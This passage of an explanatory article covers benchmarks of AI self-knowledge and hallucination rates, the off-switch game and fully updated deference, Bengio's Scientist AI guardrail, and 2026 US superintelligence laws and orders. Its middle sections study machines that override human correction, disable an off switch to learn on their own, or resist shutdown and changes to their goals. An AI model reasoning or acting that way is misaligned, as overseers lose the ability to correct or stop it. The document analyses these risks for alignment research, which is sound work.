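To calculate them, one groups the claims by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims in the group that are true, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each group and the share overall, so it is high when the system separates true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of all claims that are true.

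Suppose that four systems judge the same 100 statements, of which 50 are true.

- The first system knows nothing and gives every statement 50%.
- The second gives 90% to 40 statements, of which 36 are true, 10% to another 40, of which 4 are true, and 50% to the remaining 20, of which 10 are true.
- The third has the same knowledge as the second but hides its doubts. It gives either 100% or 0% to every statement and guesses on the 20 it doesn't know, so it is wrong on 18.
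- The fourth also gives only 100% or 0%, but it knows more and is wrong on just 12.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Some knowledge, honest | 0 | 0.128 | 0.25 | 0.122 |
| Same knowledge, always certain | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| More knowledge, always certain | 0.014 | 0.144 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

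The honest system scores better than the equally knowledgeable one that is always certain, and it almost ties with one that knows considerably more. The most knowledgeable system could still improve its score by giving probabilities of 88% and 12% instead of 100% and 0%. Its reliability term would then fall to 0 and its Brier score to about 0.106.

This works because every system judges the same statements, so uncertainty is the same for all of them. But when a system rates its confidence in its own answers, as in Humanity's Last Exam, the share of true claims depends on how much the system knows. A system that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score of 0.

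In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a simple remedy. They gave one point for a right answer and, whether the answer was right or wrong, subtracted the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore scores higher by finding better answers and by reporting its confidence honestly.

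At 0% and 100% confidence, this rule gives the same scores as the Omniscience Index. A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer with no confidence earns 0 either way, just like "I don't know". The combined rule also gives credit for partial doubt, which the index can't do.

### Whether reasoning helps

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering. This training often rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer made calibration worse, while adding the Brier penalty improved it without lowering accuracy.

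Other comparisons of released models disagree with one another, partly because they measure different things. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning training made models on average 24% worse at declining questions that have no good answer, such as those with missing facts or false premises.

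These results are compatible. A model that works through a problem may state lower confidence when the work is going badly. It may also keep working on an unanswerable question until it produces an answer. Training a model to finish problems could easily strengthen both tendencies.

The scores in *AwarenessBench* are also mixed. On the task about the limits of knowledge, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 57% and its ordinary one 37%. GPT-5 scored 56% with reasoning and 33% without. But the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 66% without reasoning to 56% with it. The two gains are weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because reasoning also raises accuracy, and a model that always says yes gets a score equal to its accuracy.

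### Whether awareness of limits has risen with breadth

Language models' breadth of knowledge has clearly grown. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the highest accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026. The highest index score rose from 5 to 44 over the same period, so the best models now give far more right answers for every wrong one.

That doesn't mean the models have become more willing to admit ignorance, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess at. The hallucination rate measures that willingness better, and it differs between the leading companies' models.

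Anthropic's models gained broader knowledge but also guessed more. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the company's lead to its low hallucination rates. The rate was about 49% for Claude Opus 4.1. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives a rate of 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the rate rose to about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. The published scores of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 imply a rate of at most about 53%, which is lower than Fable's.

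Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced as its new frontier model, has the lowest rate in the October results, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. OpenAI's rate has gone down, up and down again. It was 81% for GPT-5, below about 64% for GPT-5.1 and about 86% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra's scores imply a rate of at most about 60%.

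Models therefore haven't automatically become more aware of their limits as their knowledge has broadened. By this measure, Anthropic's models got worse before Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's improved with GPT-5.1 but were worse again by GPT-5.5, although accuracy rose considerably at both companies over the period. Jackson and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that larger models knew more facts but didn't consistently hallucinate less.

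This comparison is flawed because the questions a model fails get harder as the model improves. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 64% of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 32%, and a wrong answer may look convincing on a larger share of that 32%. This could explain some of the rise in Anthropic's rate, but it can't explain the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, since Gemini 4 Carbon fails more questions and still guesses much less.

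### Abstention as a habit

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing the limits of its knowledge. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1%. A model could achieve this by declining to answer almost every question, but its index would not be high because it would have too few right answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to be skipping mainly the questions it would get wrong than skipping at random. For every 100 questions, it gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones and skips the rest, so about 92% of its answers are right. If it were skipping at random, it would also know the answers to about 92% of the questions it skipped, and it would know far more than any other model tested.

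A language model could decline to answer hard questions without monitoring its own knowledge. It might have learned that questions about obscure court cases are usually hard and decline all of them. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions researchers who warn that apparent self-awareness in language models may be sophisticated pattern recognition. The paper describes a similar problem with animals. Pigeons will look for information that makes a difficult choice easier, which suggests that they monitor what they know. But they can't report what they are thinking, so the evidence depends on how researchers interpret their behaviour.

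Comparing models with different gaps in their knowledge can separate the two explanations. If a model's confidence predicts another model's errors as well as its own, it is probably judging how hard the question is for anyone. If it predicts its own errors better, it has some information about itself. AA-Omniscience doesn't make this comparison. The distinction matters even to a user who only wants the model to decline the right questions, because a rule based on surface features will fail when an easy-looking question has an obscure answer.

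### What search changes

Jackson and colleagues defend testing what a language model remembers, even though most people now use models that can look up facts such as birthdays on the web. They argue that a model still needs some knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym refers to. It also has to know when to search, and a poorly calibrated model will look up things it already knows and fail to look up things it doesn't.

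A model that recognises what it does not know can use search to answer a wider range of questions. Suppose each model looks up the questions it would otherwise leave unanswered and finds the right answer 80% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 would look up about 10 questions in 100 and finish with 76 right. Gemini 4 Carbon would look up about 37 and finish with 88. Gemini 4 Carbon would give more right answers despite knowing less from memory, because it recognised more of the questions it could not answer from memory.

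The example assumes that models search exactly when they would otherwise decline, which real models may not do. A developer could instead make a model search every time, which would be slow and expensive but would depend less on self-knowledge. The model would still have to judge whether the pages it found were right, and a test without tools doesn't measure that.

### Questions that nobody wrote

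Every question in these tests has an answer that its writer already knew. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to remove questions without a single clear answer from AA-Omniscience. One of these was how much the Bingham Canyon copper mine would produce at full capacity at a certain copper price. People often ask questions like that, and a good reply would point out what information is missing. Removing it was right for a quiz, but as a result, a high score shows only how well a model recognises gaps in its knowledge of settled facts.

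The mechanic who left software faults off his list could do well on such a quiz by declining every question he couldn't answer. The quiz would reveal the omission only if its writer had thought of software faults.

Forecasts come closer to testing this, because the future can include causes that neither the forecaster nor the evaluator has considered. An evaluator could ask the mechanic to assign some probability to "something else" and use the Brier score to check whether he assigned the right amount. But this works only for surprises that happen often enough to be counted. A possibility that arises once in 10,000 cases has about a 74% chance of never appearing in a test of 3,000, even if missing it would do great harm.

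## Uncertainty about goals and the willingness to be corrected

A chatbot that doesn't know its limits gives wrong answers, but people can often check them before using them. People may have to stop a machine that acts on its own, and whether it lets them can depend on how sure it is that it is doing what they want.

Uncertainty about goals is different from uncertainty about facts. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box from the attic. If it doesn't know what is in the box, it is uncertain about a fact, and it can open the box to find out. If it finds old letters, it may not know whether the owner wants to keep them, which is uncertainty about goals. Its evidence is what she says and does, including whether she reaches for its off switch. A robot could know every fact about the letters and still be wrongly certain that she wants them gone. The quizzes and calibration scores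 for language models test only knowledge of facts.

### The off-switch game

In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without any instinct for self-preservation.

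*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, gives a simple model of the problem. A robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure how much a certain action is worth to her. She knows its worth but can't write down all her preferences. The robot moves first and can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to decide whether it goes ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which chooses the action's value and reveals it only to the person.

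Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth either +10 or −20 to her. The table gives the average value of each option for a robot that is 60% sure of +10 and for one that is 99% sure.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −20 | Average when 60% sure of +10 | Average when 99% sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
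| Defer to a person who is always right | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time | 9.5 | −1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |

If the person is always right, deferring is the best choice for both robots. She allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot keeps the possible gain and avoids the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

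min(P(good) × average gain, P(bad) × average loss),

which for the less certain robot is min(0.6 × 10, 0.4 × 20) = 6. This is never negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch, however confident it is.

The proof depends on the robot being able to learn something about the action's value from her decision. If the less certain robot thought she was deciding by coin toss, deferring would be worth −1 to it, and it would prefer to switch itself off.

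### People who make mistakes

The bottom row of the table shows what happens when the person sometimes errs. The robot that is 60% sure still defers, because deferring gets it 5.3, more than the 0 or −2 it would get otherwise. The robot that is 99% sure gets 9.7 by acting and only about 9.4 by deferring, so it acts. With these payoffs, a robot stops deferring once it is more than about 97.4% sure.

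The confident robot would go ahead even if it saw her reach for the switch. If she is 95% reliable, Bayes' rule implies that her objection would lower its confidence from 99% to about 84%. The robot would conclude that she had probably made a mistake, and acting would still be worth about 5.2 on average. The same objection would lower the other robot's confidence from 60% to about 7%, and it would stop.

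If the robot is well calibrated when it is 99% sure, overriding her serves her interests on average. But if the action is good only 60% of the time when the robot is 99% sure, the robot averages −2 by acting and would average 5.3 by deferring. An overconfident robot therefore does harm and ignores the person who could prevent it.

Deferring isn't always right, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

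σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* is the average increase in her probability of allowing the action for each extra unit of value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. Deferring is attractive when the robot is unsure and her choices depend on the action's value, but not when the robot has a strong opinion and she often overrules it for no good reason.

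Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that get a noisy signal of each customer's wishes. The robots were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthens a robot's reason to defer, but it made these robots less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by letting her decide. A more capable machine could also learn by reading what she has written or watching how she lives. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, used this point against the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley, in an objection known as fully updated deference.

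Suppose the robot that is 60% sure has a fourth option. It can disable the switch, study the person until it knows what the action is worth, and act only if the value is positive. If studying the person reduces the payoff by 0.5, this option has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is more than the 5.3 the robot gets by deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that other sources of information could make a robot prefer not to defer.

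Once the machine has learned all it can, it no longer gains by deferring. According to *updated deference*, an article on this objection, the problem starts earlier, because a machine that expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns.

The article examines several repairs, and none of them works. Designers could try to make the machine believe that it can't learn people's wishes by watching them. But the machine defers only if it thinks people's choices are a good guide to the right goal, and it can learn from any good guide. Designers could instead make it believe that people's behaviour fits several possible goals. But then the machine can probably find something that fits all those goals even better. If it can't tell whether the right goal is to make paperclips or staples, for example, it can fill half the universe with each. Finally,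 its uncertainty might have nothing to do with human behaviour, but then it would have no reason to defer.

### When the machine's model of human wishes is wrong

A defender of Russell's approach can reply that a machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs to defer. In the example, the fourth option benefits the person, who gets 5.5 instead of 5.3. *updated deference* accepts this reply. If designers could specify starting beliefs that the evidence would reliably turn into true human values, they could let the machine improve itself at any speed. But according to the article, every formal proposal for such starting beliefs had quickly failed as of 2017.

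Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give another reason to keep the switch. Even a machine that knows exactly what people want may lack a fact that those people know. The household robot might know that its owner would never want to hurt the cat, but not that the cat is asleep in the box. This is a good reason for today's machines to defer, but a weaker one for a superintelligence, which would usually know more facts than the people supervising it.

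The hardest case, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work, is one in which the machine's model of human wishes is wrong. A hospital scheduling system might assume that patients want either shorter waits or shorter journeys, when they most want to see the same doctor each time. This is the problem of a state space that is too small, applied to goals. The system treats each complaint as evidence for one of the two wrong answers, so it can become almost certain of one of them.

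In the off-switch game, a robot with this fault might be 99% sure that an action is worth +10 when its true value is −20. The robot acts and loses 20, whereas it would have lost only 1 on average by deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time. More evidence may not help, because the robot interprets all of it with the same faulty model. It also has a reason to resist changes to that model, just as a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist changes to the goal.

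Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would welcome more information about it, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

In *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly*, a reader says that learning what people want is the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned machine would find that knowledge useful. It is harder to make the machine treat what it has learned as its own goal.

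Solving the problem would require a machine that expected its own conclusions about goals to be wrong even after considering all the evidence, and that took people's attempts to shut it down as a sign of this. It is hard to see why such a machine wouldn't just correct its conclusions. The article *updated deference* compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. The machine would similarly have to believe that any goal it settled on would be wrong, and that shutting down was the only good choice left. The article suggests this only as a research direction.

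### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build a highly capable machine that has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and called the design Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities, but it wouldn't try to bring anything about. They hoped researchers could use it to build even smarter AIs, and thought using AI agents for that work would be particularly dangerous. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) also mentions using it to speed up science and supervise more powerful systems.

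Scientist AI could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence scores only agents. Scientist AI would therefore have no score until someone added a program that turned its predictions into actions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The first step is to separate facts from claims. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text and may pick up human drives in the process. For Scientist AI, a program would first rewrite the text as records of who said what. "This supplement cures colds" would become "a certain magazine said in 2019 that this supplement cures colds", which is true whether or not the supplement works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts.

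The system would then look for explanations of these records. One part, the Explainer, would propose statements that might account for them, and the other, the Predictor, would estimate how likely each statement was. For every recorded claim, the Explainer would have to consider that the claim might be true.

Suppose a hundred magazines praise the supplement. The system might give a 20% chance that the supplement works and an 80% chance that the magazines all copied one press release. A new trial has a 90% chance of finding a benefit if the supplement works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The system should predict a benefit with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. A system that repeated the magazines would be far too confident that the supplement works, while one that considered only the most likely explanation would put the chance of a benefit at 5%.

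### Guarding against overconfidence

Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor with an ideal reasoner that starts from the same beliefs, has the same data and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The Predictor lacks what they call epistemic caution if it is nearly certain of something when the ideal reasoner isn't. At one setting, for example, it fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when the ideal reasoner would give it less than 90%, or below 5% when the ideal reasoner would give it more than 10%.

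They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor's probabilities ever closer to the ideal ones on the questions people ask. Achieving that is most of the difficulty. The ideal reasoner can also be wrong if its data or starting beliefs are bad.

A separate program, the guardrail, would use the Predictor's estimates to compare the odds of some specified harm with and without an answer. It would withhold the answer if giving it raised the logarithm of those odds (the log-odds) by a set amount, such as 0.5. An answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% would increase the log-odds by about 1.1, so the guardrail would withhold it. One that raised the risk from 10% to 10.2% would increase them by only about 0.02, so the guardrail would release it, although both answers add 0.2 percentage points of risk. A hundred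 increases of that size in the log-odds would raise the risk from 10% to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up, and say that designers must also check the total risk of a deployment.

Withholding an answer can do harm, for example when a system is helping an ambulance crew. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice and note that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

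Goals are uncertain at this stage too, because somebody has to define the harm. The system can consider several readings of a phrase such as "severe harm to mental health" and allow for the worst one. But it would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would converge on the moral truth. They think a definition of harm that a machine couldn't get around would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

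### The argument that it would have no hidden goals

A predictor could, in principle, learn to make its own forecasts come true. For example, a published forecast of a bank run can cause one. To avoid encouraging this, training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, though the Predictor could still forecast those effects. If a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 90% would both prove accurate once published, a separate program with public rules would choose between them, and it could choose the safer one.

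Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main theorem is

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group Predictors by how far each one's answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

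They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and to severely harm 100 users it would have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Errors in one network are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same weights produce every answer. If a Predictor had never learned that slowly growing emotional dependence can be harmful, it might approve all 10,000 replies. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to think *R* is tiny, and they concede that nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Testers who found many dangerous Predictors could show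 that a claimed value of *R* was too low, but finding none wouldn't prove that the value was right.

The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't count. A machine could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be unaware of an important limit to its knowledge.

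### Progress and doubts by late 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at $40 million. Infobae reports that by January 2026 Bengio had become very confident that AI systems without hidden goals were possible. In July 2026, LawZero published its mathematical argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions.

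The argument is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but they don't provide a finished algorithm, and they leave tests of that program and of epistemic caution to future work. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating "core components" at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

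Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the Predictor might never learn to judge facts directly and might only repeat what people would say, because nearly all text outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims. They reply that the Predictor should favor a true explanation because it accounts for many claims at once. If a drug works, for example, that one fact explains reports from many doctors in different countries. They accept that this needs testing. A widely shared mistake could also produce similar reports everywhere, so the test would have to include subjects on which most sources are wrong.

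Another objection is that a network may represent things internally that never appear in its answers. Requiring it to state its explanations in ordinary language should expose some of these, but Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution. They also point out that an honest Predictor could become part of an agent, whose safety would need a separate argument.

LawZero's approach also raises practical doubts. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need someone to fund training on the scale of the leading AI companies. According to Infobae, Bengio admits that most of those companies still prefer to build agents.

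## Superintelligence in laws, bills and company statements

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it precisely enough for a company to know when it is breaking the law, while a rough definition is enough for researchers who only want to describe the general direction of progress. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban machines that exceed people across most domains. Six days later, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", whether or not it outperforms people at anything.

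### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

Under Trump's Executive Order 14434, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order's stated reason is that the most advanced systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence and "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

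The order's definition is much broader than that reasoning suggests. For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever "artificial intelligence" means in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, the term covers a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system perceives an environment, uses automated analysis to turn what it perceives into a model, and works out options from that model.

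A spam filter fits this description. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It reads each message, compares it with a model of what junk looks like, and decides where the message goes. Agencies would now call the filter "Super Intelligence" even if it often misfiled mail, because the definition doesn't compare the system with people, which is almost all that Bostrom's definition does.

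Trump's order treats this definition as temporary. It gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to send him draft legislation with a new definition that reflects the abilities of advanced systems. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the definition of artificial intelligence, and to propose matching changes to other statutes. The 60 days ended on 28 November, but at the start of December it was still unclear whether he had sent anything. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will become public.

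Until Congress acts, the order changes what agencies call the technology but not which technology the law covers. It imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. A new statutory definition would matter much more because many federal contracts, reporting duties and grant programmes rely on the current one, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. For example, if an agency's contract rules used the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" and Congress narrowed it to the most advanced models, the rules might no longer cover a simple program that ranks job applicants.

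According to the same analysis, states may keep the old term and definition. A company could then have to follow state AI rules and federal SI rules that cover different products.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Arnold & Porter, its controls and audits are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced models of their time. The accord's commitments therefore concern only the most powerful systems, whereas in the order the term superintelligence also covers spam filters.

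### Making the term mandatory

Trump's public comments have gone further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day the 60 days ran out, he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". He added that Paul Atkins, who chairs the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence" (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026).

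Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* notes that Trump didn't explain how the requirement would work or when it would start. The SEC could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies whose filings use the old term. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, including an estimate of the costs and benefits of switching.

Such a rule might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, the free-speech group FIRE accepts that an agency can choose the words its employees use in official communications. But it argues that making companies repeat the president's value judgement about a technology would be compelled speech.

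The SEC can define a term and tell companies that using a similar one would mislead investors. This power is especially awkward here because the defined term could itself mislead them. If a supermarket chain used a program to predict how much milk to order, its investors would understand "AI" well enough. But if the chain had to report that it runs its warehouses with "super intelligence", some might think it owned something extraordinary.

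Trump defends the new name as more accurate. At the United Nations in September, he said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI. These motives help explain why the order applies the name to everything from milk forecasts to frontier models.

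### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

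The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changes the first test so that a system must exceed human performance "across most domains", not just match it. It also adds destroying humanity to the second test, which had mentioned only disempowering it. A court would give more weight to the bill's wording than to either summary.

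The early version of the first test is considerably broader than the later one because it also counts domains in which a system only equals people. Suppose a system is better than people in 4 of 20 domains, equal to them in 12 and worse in 4. The early version would ban it because it matches or exceeds people in 16 domains, which is surely a broad range. The later version would not, because the system exceeds people in only 4. The early version would in effect ban artificial general intelligence as well.

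Neither version specifies which people the machine has to outperform. A model could easily write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. Google DeepMind's threshold would be useless in court, but it does specify which people.

The second test doesn't depend on breadth. A system that excelled at designing viruses but knew little history might pass it. This makes sense in a bill about danger, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect some catastrophic abilities to arrive before general intelligence. But the test requires a system to be able to carry out its plan as well as make it. A program that could write a complete plan for overthrowing a government but had no access to money, machines or accomplices might not qualify.

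The ban also covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. Deception could be the hardest to apply. A chatbot that invents a birthday has given a false answer, but it hasn't deceived anyone if it had no better information. To tell deception from error, an inspector would need to know what the system had treated as true, which is close to testing whether it knows what it doesn't know.

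The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public. According to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. People who recklessly violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

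Some people who build AI want a ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the subject seriously but prefers a more measured approach.

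The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The bill will still lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. They could then settle on one version of the first test.

### Testing before banning

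A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal programme to test AI systems and give Congress empirical data on which to base regulation, according to the copy of their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on Congress.wiki. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the fine for violations as at least $1,000,000 a day.

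A legislator can support this bill without deciding what superintelligence is, because the bill selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, which their developers can work out. Testing first and defining later seems sensible, since the tests could help Congress choose a better definition. But this could take years, and Sanders and Casar believe that development is too dangerous to continue in the meantime.

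The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

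This is a much higher standard than either version in the Sanders-Casar summaries. A machine that beat 99% of people at everything would not meet it. The Statement is a call to governments rather than a law, so it didn't have to include a way to check whether a machine meets the standard.

### How companies use the word

Technology companies were using "superintelligence" to describe their plans before Trump's order. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described a "personal superintelligence" that would know its user well and help with the user's own goals. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote about "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control.

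Neither man said how well a machine must perform to fit his phrase. "Personal" describes whom the machine would help, and "humanist" its purpose. Suleyman also favoured systems focused on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that was far better than every doctor at diagnosis but had no other knowledge could be a superintelligence in his sense, while Bostrom's definition would exclude it for lack of breadth.

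On their autumn calls with investors about quarterly results, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replaced "AI" with the federal term, "super intelligence", according to a CNBC report described in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". Microsoft's choice suggests that its leaders still see superintelligence as an aim rather than a name for its current products.

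When Zuckerberg spoke of superintelligence in 2025, an investor could assume he meant something Meta hoped to build. After the order, he could also mean the software that already chooses which advertisements people see.

### A calculator, a chess engine and a frontier model

The table applies the legal texts and the Statement to three systems. The answers are readings of the wording, not rulings by a court.

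| Text | What qualifies | Calculator | Chess engine | Frontier model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | any AI under existing US law | no | probably | yes |
| Sanders-Casar summary, early September | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains | no | no | arguably |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 23 September | exceeds people across most domains | no | no | disputed |
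| Sanders-Casar, second test | can destroy or disempower humanity | no | no | not shown |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | training computation above a threshold | no | almost certainly not | probably |
| Statement on Superintelligence | significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks | no | no | no |

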